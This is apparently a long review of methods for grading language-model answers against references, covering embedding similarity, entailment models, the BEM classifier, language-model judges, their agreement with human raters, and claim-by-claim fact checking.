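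*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test using groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes the meaning. A model passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, passed almost every time when the distractor changed a name. They did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as a colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. "Napoleon defeated Wellington" is a relation error because it keeps the names in "Wellington defeated Napoleon" but swaps their roles.

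Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" are "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". A model was scored as correct if its embedding of the question was closer to that of the right answer than to that of the wrong one. Across all models and 18 number formats, accuracy averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8. The average for four-digit whole numbers was 50%. Years are also written as four-digit whole numbers, although the test didn't include dates.

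This task is more demanding than grading against a reference, because the model has to detect that 20 is more than 15, while a grader only has to distinguish 20 from 5. In another experiment, closer to grading, Deng and colleagues embedded a sentence about a shareholder 1,000 times, with his holding set to every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. The cos similarities were clustered close to 1. They were lower when the researchers embedded the numbers alone, so the surrounding sentence had masked much of the difference. The models also chose the right answer more often when the researchers removed the financial context and asked only "Which number is above 200?"

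### Right and wrong answers to the same question

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tests these weaknesses on language models' answers. The paper is about uncertainty estimation, in which a program samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The program must determine whether two answers give the same fact, just as a grader must when comparing a candidate with a reference.

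One test paired 1,000 correct answers to NQ-Open questions with copies in which a language model had replaced only the key fact. For example, it changed Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859." Two other tests each used 1,000 pairs of correct texts that differed in length or form. The table gives the average scores, including those of an encoder that Hoche and colleagues retrained to fix the problem.

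| Pair | Desired score | Sentence encoder | Entailment cross-encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and copy with a wrong fact | Low | 0.91 | not reported | 0.45 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | not reported | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference ("Paris") | High | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The ordinary sentence encoder gave false near-copies an average score of 0.91 and correct sentences an average of 0.36 against a one-word reference. Any threshold between these figures would accept the typical false sentence and reject the typical true one. The entailment model had a different problem, which was that a long answer may include a detail, such as the publication date, that the short answer doesn't imply. Entailment then holds only from the long answer to the short one.

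The vectors inside a language model did no better than the sentence encoder at telling different facts apart. Hoche and colleagues took the vectors at the last token. The 491 pairs that gave different facts but ended in the same four words had an average cosine similarity of 0.87.

BERTScore can miss a reversal that runs through a whole text. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked language models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In one condition the models received the abstracts of the original studies, and in another the same abstracts with every factual claim negated. The models generally accepted the false evidence and wrote false conclusions from it. A panel of three language-model judges scored the conclusions against the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5.

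| Model | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

For five of the seven models in the study, BERTScore rose slightly when the evidence was false, though by no more than the standard errors of about 0.01. Conclusions that the models wrote without any abstracts still scored between 0.83 and 0.85, although the judges usually marked them well below those written with true abstracts. BERTScore therefore barely reflected differences in quality, whether the evidence was false or missing. Nine people with medical or biological training checked the judges' marks, but not for the negated condition. Even so, a fall of about two points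 on a five-point scale is hard to attribute to judging error.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with science answers in *ReFACT*. In early trials, BERTScore gave more than 0.85 to plausible answers with inverted facts, so the researchers scored corrections by exact match instead.

A cosine near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that two texts agree. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of users' replies. The average cosines ran from 99.1% to 99.5%, and the paper concludes that the models preserved the meaning in different words. But the vectors came from a RoBERTa model without similarity training, which probably gives almost any two English texts a cosine near 1. The paper gives no score for unrelated answers that could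 rule this out. An entailment model in the same study classed 86% to 90% of the pairs as neutral, meaning that the answer neither followed from the summary nor contradicted it.

### Separating wording from meaning

A cosine of 0.91 for a false near-copy does not prove that the encoder ignored the false fact. Nearly all the words were the same, and a true sentence with as many shared words might have scored 0.97. To find out, a test has to vary wording and meaning separately. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, did this with a two-by-two design. Here is how it would look for the penicillin reference:

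| | Most words shared | Few words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin during 1928" | "It was found in 1928 by the bacteriologist Fleming" |
| Different meaning | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | "It was found in 1938 by the bacteriologist Fleming" |

People who write test cases by hand tend to fill only two of these cells. They reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, and they paraphrase a sentence by rewriting all of it. In Frias's material, the word overlap with the original (shared words divided by all the distinct words in both texts) was about 0.72 for these reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. Comparing these two groups therefore can't show whether a model responds to meaning or to wording.

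Frias tested how well nine encoder configurations could tell whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original constraint. When the wording was unbalanced, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. When the wording was balanced across the four cells, the same configurations had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.82, so the zeros don't show that the encoders get meaning backwards.

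The most direct comparison balances word overlap by using reversals and paraphrases that both share about 72% of their words with the original. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 over the two tasks, so they detected the change in meaning when word overlap was equal. Other encoders did not, and the one in the production system that Frias examined did no better than chance on the balanced test.

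The study is small, with ten original texts per task and four variants of each, for 80 pairs labelled by a single annotator. The AUROC of 0.90 was calculated from only ten reversals and ten paraphrases, and its 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated all the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions or hypotheses rather than answers to questions. The point about test design is more secure than the figures for particular encoders. Frias made the same mistake in an early comparison, where reversing a text moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. With overlap held constant, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and Frias withdrew the earlier claim.

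### Training on wrong answers

If topic and wording dominate because training rewards them, different training examples should help. The retrained encoder of Hoche and colleagues takes the question and one answer as its input and produces a single vector. To make the examples, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and a language-model judge marked each answer correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each triplet has a correct answer a, another correct answer p and an incorrect answer n, and training reduces:

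max(cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2, 0)

This is Reimers and Gurevych's triplet formula with cosines instead of distances and a margin of 0.2. All three answers respond to the same question, so the encoder can't separate them by topic alone.

Hoche and colleagues then put the new encoder into existing uncertainty methods and tested them on six language models and six other datasets. For each question, the program computed an uncertainty score from how much 20 sampled answers disagreed. The best existing method had a mean AUROC of 0.68, and the best with the new encoder had 0.76. These figures measure how well uncertainty scores flag questions that a model got wrong, not how well the encoder grades an answer against a reference. The correctness labels came from another language-model judge.

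Varying the training showed which part of the recipe mattered most:

| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Pairs of correct answers only | 0.650 |
| With incorrect examples from other questions | 0.705 |
| With incorrect answers to the same question | 0.759 |
| With incorrect answers to the same question, but without the question as input | 0.742 |

Using wrong answers to the same question, instead of answers to other questions, added 0.054. Giving the encoder the question added only 0.017, possibly because many answers repeat the question's wording, so the encoder can often infer the question from the answer.

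The training also changed which words count most. In 232 correct answers to trivia questions, the token with the largest weight in the encoder's average was part of the accepted answer 72% of the time, compared with 4% for a token picked at random. Weight moves away from words that all the answers share, which addresses the dilution caused by averaging.

The encoder still measures whether two sentences mean the same thing, not whether they are true. It gives a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France. This works for grading, which compares each answer with a correct reference, but an uncertainty method that uses the encoder to compare a model's answers with each other will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

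*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tried a related method on longer texts, without questions. For each of 83,263 passages from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, a language model wrote one version with the same facts in a different style and another with the same wording except for one changed fact, such as magnesium to beryllium. Before training, a small embedding model placed the false version closer to the original than the accurate one in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. After training, it still did so in about 71%.

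| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Mean cosine, false near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Faithful rewrite scores higher | 0.42% | 29.37% |

The averages are now in the right order, but most individual cases are not. This can happen because the margins are larger in the minority of cases the model gets right. A grader scores individual answers, so the last row matters more.

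The 99.58% also comes from the lopsided comparison that Frias warns about. The rewrites averaged 574 words, while the near-copies averaged 116, the same as the originals, so length and wording both favoured the false version. The training data also contain no true near-copies, so the model could have learned partly to give lower scores to any text that closely follows the original. Adeola found almost no link between a rewrite's length and its margin after training, but acknowledges that differences in style may still have helped.

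The new model has faults that would matter in grading. It penalises omissions heavily. One football summary that experts rated fully consistent with its article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because it left out details. An answer to a question should leave out whatever the user didn't ask for, and a model that isn't given the question can't distinguish the omissions that matter from those that don't. Shared names can also raise the score of a false summary. One that put the right Liverpool players and staff into invented claims about drug use rose from 0.41 to 0.89. Over 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between the model's scores and experts' ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

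### Embeddings, training or threshold

The embeddings contain some of the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that match text with images and subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The differences pointed in broadly the same direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, and were about 31% as long as a full embedding. The encoders had therefore recorded the "not" consistently, and the information was lost when cosine similarity reduced the comparison to one number. The results from Frias's best encoders support this explanation. Embeddings seem to represent numbers less well, since even recent models with billions of parameters performed close to chance on four-digit numbers.

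The threshold adds errors of its own. Frias tested the similarity grader from LlamaIndex, a popular software library. By default, the grader accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong texts, and it accepted right ones only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. A production check meant to catch changes in the meaning of instructions did worse. It missed all 56 harmful changes because it raised an alarm only below 0.60, and the lowest cosine for any harmful change was 0.83. One of the changes it missed, from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", had a cosine of 0.96.

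Choosing a better threshold would not have solved this, because the best threshold for texts that share many words differed from the best one for texts that share few by between 0.11 and 0.56 (median 0.26). Using a single threshold for both groups instead of a separate one for each lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right texts accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, by 0.05 to 0.15. Frias also tried a rule that takes word overlap into account. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to fit it but 0.53, close to chance, on texts from a separate writing session.

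The training goal is probably the largest cause of these high scores. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the training, keeping the same architecture and starting weights, the average score of false near-copies fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The test pairs and training questions came from separate parts of the same dataset, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. However, AUROC also rose on other datasets, which shows that the improvement does carry over. Even the retrained encoder needs a well-chosen threshold. When one of the uncertainty methods used it to group answers by meaning, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the mean AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75.

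## Do entailment models and language-model judges grade answers better?

An embedding metric scores how similar two texts are, so someone has to choose the score at which an answer counts as correct. Classifiers trained on human equivalence verdicts, entailment models and language-model judges are meant to determine directly whether the candidate answer gives the information in the reference. In DIVER-QA, a 2025 test of all three, they beat ROUGE-L and BERTScore by a wide margin, though the test's design exaggerates it.

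### BEM, a classifier trained on equivalence

BEM, short for BERT matching, is a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on human judgments of whether answers were equivalent. They ran question-answering systems on SQuAD, removed every answer that matched a reference exactly, and showed raters the rest along with the question, the Wikipedia passage and the reference. Raters counted an answer as equivalent to the reference if it omitted nothing relevant and added nothing misleading or superfluous. They accepted 55% of these answers, all of which exact match would have marked wrong.

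BEM is a cross-encoder because it takes the candidate, the reference and the question as a single input. Unlike the cross-encoders trained on the STS Benchmark, it was trained on 9,090 judgments of answers to given questions. The table shows how often each method matched human judgments on 5,831 other pairs, both with a threshold of 0.5 and with the threshold that worked best on the training data.

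| Method | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything (exact match) | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM, made symmetric | 84.6% | – |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Making BEM symmetric, so that the candidate and the reference are interchangeable, lowers its performance by five percentage points, which supports the view that answer equivalence is asymmetric. Giving BEM the question has a smaller effect. On answers from one system, BEM agreed with people 89.3% of the time without the question and 90.7% with it. Adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered agreement to 89.5%.

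BEM's errors largely cancel out when measuring a system's overall accuracy. Luke, then the leading SQuAD system, was 96.8% accurate according to human judgments, 97.0% according to BEM, and 89.8% according to exact match.

All these answers were short phrases copied from a passage. A language model may add made-up details, such as a middle name or a more precise date. Bulian and colleagues found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts such additions.

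### Entailment and its direction

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. To grade an answer, a program enters the candidate as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, and takes the probability of entailment as the score. Here is what a perfect entailment model would find for the reference "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928":

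| Candidate | Implies the reference? | Implied by the reference? | Good answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Scot Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" | No | Yes | No, the date is missing |
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | No | No | No |
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in Paris in 1928" | Yes | No | No, the place is false |

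If the inputs were swapped, the grader would accept the answer without a date, because everything in it follows from the reference. If the grader required entailment in both directions, it would reject an answer for adding the harmless detail that Fleming was a Scot. That requirement is too strict for grading language models, whose answers often contain more than the reference. It also explains why correct answers of unequal length had low entailment scores in the previous section.

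If we check only whether the candidate implies the reference, we enforce Bulian and colleagues' condition that nothing relevant is missing, but not their condition that nothing misleading is added, so the answer with Paris passes. This method can also fail a correct answer when the reference includes details the question didn't ask for. If the reference mentioned St Mary's Hospital, for example, an answer with only Fleming's name and the date would fail.

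Many reference answers are single words, which make no claim on their own for another text to imply. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) solves this by putting the question before both the reference and the model's answer. For example, one question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". A model answered that both were American, which implies "yes" only if the entailment model's input includes the question.

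### Judges and the third label

A language-model judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains instructions, the question, the reference and the candidate, and the judge replies with a grade. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) prints a prompt with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The prompt includes examples of each and specifies that a false statement is incorrect even when hedged. On the penicillin question, "I think it was Fleming, possibly in 1938" would be incorrect, while "I can't answer this without looking it up" would be not attempted. In 84% of responses, the study's default judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a human annotator about whether the model had declined to answer.

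With only two grades, an honest refusal counts the same as a false answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, keeps the two apart. It covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines three scores. If c is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly and w the percentage that it answers wrongly, then:

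- accuracy = c
- net score = c − w
- hallucination rate = w / (100 − c)

The remaining questions are those that the model declined or answered only in part. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, guessing instead of declining always raises its expected accuracy. But it changes the expected net score in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it raises that score only if p is above one half.

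The choice of score changed which model led in early November 2026. The figures in italics are calculated from the published ones and rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | *22%* | *10%* | 46 | *69%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | *59%* | *5%* | *37%* | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but also more than four times as many false ones. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the early November results, at 4%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

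### DIVER-QA

Balamurali and Cheng compared the three kinds of grader with older metrics on DIVER-QA, a set of 3,000 answers. They took 120 questions from each of five datasets: SQuAD, TriviaQA, AdversarialQA (questions written to be hard for models), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Five language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, answered all 600 questions. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority judgment was used. Any two of them usually agreed on more than 95% of a model's answers.

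The entailment model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained on these datasets for grading. Balamurali and Cheng also tested a combination of entailment with a check for verbatim matches:

- z = w₁ × e + w₂ × m
- probability of being correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the first line, e is the entailment probability, and m is 1 if the candidate contains the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. In the second line, e is Euler's number. The program accepts an answer if the probability is above 0.5. The researchers fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ on 5,000 other HotpotQA questions. The printed formula can't be complete, because with positive weights z is never negative, and the program would accept practically every answer. The fitted model presumably also had a negative constant, since logistic regression software normally fits a constant along with the weights.

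The paper reports accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient for each method. These figures are enough to calculate how many errors of each type a method made, to within an answer or two. They imply that people accepted 2,186 of the answers and rejected 814. The calculated counts are in italics.

| Method | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
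|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 0.07 | *2,144* | *0* |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 | *2,139* | *3* |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 | *1,467* | *70* |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.00 | *801* | *512* |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 | *273* | *258* |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 | *387* | *105* |
| Entailment | 83.6% | 0.65 | *416* | *77* |
| Entailment and verbatim match | 84.5% | 0.66 | *370* | *95* |

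The abstract gives the combined method's accuracy as 89.9%, but that figure isn't in the results table. The table gives 84.5%, which is consistent with the other two statistics, so it is the figure to use.

BEM accepted almost a third of the wrong answers, compared with 9% for the entailment model, which fits BEM's known leniency towards added detail. The entailment model erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Adding the verbatim check made it accept 46 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones.

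#### How the thresholds affect the comparison

Balamurali and Cheng used an untuned threshold of 0.5 for ROUGE-L, token F1, BERTScore and BLEURT. Extra words lower ROUGE-L F1 so much that an answer of three or more words always fails this threshold against a one-word reference. ROUGE-L accepted 50 of the 3,000 answers, 47 of them correctly. Accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 72.9%.

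The coefficient of 0.06 thus mostly reflects the threshold, and is weak evidence of whether ROUGE-L gives higher scores to better answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that it often does. In Bulian and colleagues' data, tuning the threshold raised token F1's agreement with people by seven points. Tuning would probably have helped the overlap metrics in DIVER-QA too, although it couldn't have removed the effect of answer length.

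BERTScore's result is also suspect because BLEURT has the same F1 and Matthews coefficient, and its accuracy differs only in the last decimal place. The paper attributes this to turning both scores into yes-or-no verdicts, but two different models are very unlikely to produce matching totals on all five datasets. A mix-up in the code seems more plausible, in which case the 0.25 belongs to only one of the two metrics.

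#### Entailment against GPT-4o

Out of 3,000 answers, the combined method graded 27 more correctly than GPT-4o did. That is effectively a tie, since each accuracy has a sampling error of more than a percentage point. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had to reply with a single digit and could not reason first. Llama 3.1 8B, under the same restriction, did no better than chance. The result shows that a small entailment model can match a 2024 judge that answers immediately, but not that it can match current judges, which can reason before they grade.

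Accuracy also varied by dataset. The better methods scored more than 90% on SQuAD but only 65% to 74% on MedQA. BEM did best on SQuAD, the source of its training data.

### SMILE: keywords plus meaning

The verbatim check in DIVER-QA suggests that exact words remain useful even to a grader that compares meaning. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, apply the same idea to embeddings. Their method has three steps:

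1. A small language model turns the question and the short reference into a full sentence. For a question about a conversion rate with the reference "8", it writes "The conversion rate of an event is 8".
2. The meaning score is the cosine similarity between this sentence and the candidate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. The keyword score averages two numbers. One is 1 if the candidate contains the original reference and 0 if it doesn't. The other is the highest similarity between the reference and any short run of words in the candidate.

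The final score is 0.3 × meaning + 0.7 × keywords. (The printed formula also halves the total, which conflicts with the paper's statement that scores run from 0 to 1.) Suppose the reference is "1928", the candidate gives 1938, and the similarities, which are invented for this example, are 0.95 for meaning and 0.90 for the closest word. The keyword score is (0 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.45, and the total is 0.60. With the right year, the keyword score would be 1 and the total at least 0.98.

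This is a much wider gap than cosine similarity usually gives, but the same penalty applies to a correct synonym. An answer that doesn't contain the reference verbatim can score at most 0.65, so "kitten" for "cat" may score no better than 1938 for 1928.

Kendre and colleagues labelled 225 answers themselves, 25 from each of nine datasets on text, images and video. SMILE's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the labels, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o as judge, 0.59 for a containment check and 0.44 for ROUGE-L. But GPT-4o had used the original short references, and its correlation rose to 0.78 with SMILE's full-sentence references. On one text dataset it rose from 0.29 to 0.94, which mainly shows how unstable a correlation over 25 answers is. SMILE and GPT-4o were also almost level, at 0.82 each, in a larger test on about 10,000 answers from Wang and colleagues' collection.

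The meaning score may add very little. When the researchers removed one component, the average correlation fell only to 0.78, and when they removed the other, it fell to 0.42. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which component's removal produced which result. According to the text, keywords contributed most, and a separate experiment that varied the weights supports this. If that is right, keywords alone reach a correlation of 0.78 and the meaning score adds 0.01.

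### Where judges go wrong

#### Faulty references and questions

A judge that compares answers with a reference will reject a true answer if the reference is wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, such an error would lower a model's accuracy and raise its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions when it updated the test in October, but did not state how many in its announcement.

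An ambiguous question can have the same effect. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), a set of quiz questions in Telugu, gives the example "What was our country's first satellite?" In Telugu, "our" implied India, and a model correctly answered Aryabhata. Given the English translation, the same model answered Sputnik. The reference answer is still Aryabhata, but a judge cannot tell from the English question which country the quizmaster meant.

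Tests such as DIVER-QA can't detect this weakness because their annotators judged whether an answer matched the reference. If the reference was wrong, the human verdict was wrong in the same way.

#### Fluent wrong answers

In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), small language models solved 50 statistics problems and then graded the solutions against references. One problem concerns a gambler who starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 first is 50/200, or 0.25. One solution set up an irrelevant table of probabilities and arrived at about 0.05. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gave it 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, with feedback describing it as mostly correct. The feedback criticised only the starting position, and its correction would have started the gambler at $0. A flawless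 solution to another problem got 4.5.

DeepSeek wrote the best solutions of the models in the study but was the worst of the three judges, so a model that answers well doesn't necessarily grade well. Its grades had a Kendall's tau of 0.30 with human grades, compared with 0.54 for a Llama model trained on statistics questions. All three judges still matched human grades much more closely than BLEU (0.10) and BERTScore (0.02) did.

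Larger judges make such mistakes too. Kendre and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer that included a neat table. They attribute this to a known bias towards concrete detail.

#### Strictness and leniency

Judges also differ from people in how complete they require an answer to be. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict, and the paper gives the example of an answer that was consistent with the facts but underspecified. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge, GPT-5.4, was too lenient. It used the same scale from 0 to 2 as the human raters, with three graded examples in its prompt, and gave an average correctness score of 1.44, compared with their 1.24. Its weighted kappa with them was only 0.14. The raters often disagreed with one another, which explains part of the low agreement but not the judge's higher average.

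In *VākQA*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more lenient than people on poor answers and stricter on good ones. Some of this pattern is unavoidable on a scale from 1 to 5, because a judge that disagrees with a human score of 1 can only go higher, and one that disagrees with a 5 can only go lower.

#### Prompts and answer styles

The format of the reply can determine whether a small judge grades well or badly, as the Llama model in DIVER-QA shows. Instructions matter too. When Kendre and colleagues prompted their two judges to extract a short answer before grading, both did worse, and GPT-3.5's correlation with human verdicts was only 0.48.

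*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies a related task, deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the expected label, judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that didn't match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did. The paper attributes this to anchoring, in which the judge relies on the label it has seen. Another likely cause is that people gave nearly all the matching pairs very high scores (9.8 on average), and correlations tend to be low when scores vary so little.

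The judge in *BenGER* followed human grades less closely when a language model had written the solution. On whether a solution reached the right legal result, the correlation with human grades was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini also passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader when the solutions were human-written, but failed it when they were model-written. If these figures come from the 45 solutions described earlier, a model wrote only 15 of them, so the drop could be due to chance. A real drop would be a serious problem, because judges mostly grade text written by models.

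### Agreement with which people?

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people the researchers asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had rated. The judge was Qwen2.5, an open model, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the largest version's correlation with each panel's average rating and the correlation between the panels.

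| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The same judge looks moderately good or useless depending on whether it is compared with the experts or the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. Their ratings depended partly on the article but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, while the experts' ratings differed clearly between systems.

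This weakens the common argument that when annotators agree closely, any large disagreement with a judge is unlikely to come from the annotators. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes this argument based on an average correlation of 0.97 among its nine annotators. The argument holds for random variation, but Narayanan's crowdworkers also agreed with one another fairly well, and a judge that matched the experts would still have failed when measured against the crowdworkers.

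Judging summaries involves more taste than judging factual answers, so the panels should disagree less about names and dates. But their ratings of consistency with the article, the quality closest to factual correctness, were almost unrelated. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores in the second.

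### What stronger judges have improved

Stronger judges are better at recognising the same answer in different words. In *VākQA*, Akkiraju and colleagues compared four judges' ratings of 400 Telugu answers with those of five native speakers. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.57 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, about 0.8 for Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 0.86 for Gemini. The 12-billion model gave "March 23" the lowest mark because the reference had "March twenty-three", while Gemini gave it full marks. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the 12-billion model on all 2,001 questions, 46% of the answers received a lower score and 21% a higher one. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had adjusted the judges' prompt to bring their scores closer to human ratings.

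Language-model judges now have high overall agreement with human graders on factual answers in some tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on obscure knowledge, used GPT-5.6-Sol to give each answer one of three grades. Three graduate students graded four models' answers by the same criteria.

| Model that answered | Fully correct according to people | Fully correct according to the judge | Kappa |
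|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | 0.88 |

The judge's grades matched human grades on 90% to 93% of each model's answers and ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four models slightly too high, its own answers by 2.0 points and the others' by 0.9 to 1.5. The difference is too small to prove that the judge favours its own answers, but it could matter when two models are a point apart.

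A newer judge isn't always a better one. Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna ranked chat systems less accurately than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 graded more generously than people using the same scale. Even a more capable judge won't correct a wrong reference answer if it is told to compare answers with that reference.

A larger judge did not close the gap between Narayanan's two panels either. As Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

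## How is factual accuracy checked claim by claim?

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies written by language models. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 separate facts in 155 words, and 40% of their sentences combined facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A single verdict gives little information about such an answer. If one error makes the whole text wrong, a biography with two-thirds of its facts right gets the same score as one with a tenth right. Adding a middle label such as "partly supported" doesn't solve the problem, because graders can disagree about where it applies.

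Claim checkers compare each statement with evidence instead of a reference answer, so they also work for questions with many good answers. Take the sentence "Alexander Fleming, a Scottish bacteriologist, discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital in 1938". It contains five atomic claims:

- Fleming was Scottish.
- Fleming was a bacteriologist.
- Fleming discovered penicillin.
- Fleming discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital.
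- Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938.

Four of the five claims are true, so the sentence has a factual precision of 0.80. The result depends on how finely the program splits the sentence. If it leaves out "Fleming discovered penicillin", which two other claims repeat, precision falls to 3/4, or 0.75.

### From an answer to a score

Most claim checkers follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
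2. It words each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer.
3. A search program looks for evidence, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. Another model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, given that evidence.
5. A formula turns the labels into a score for the answer, and averaging over many answers gives a score for the model that wrote them.

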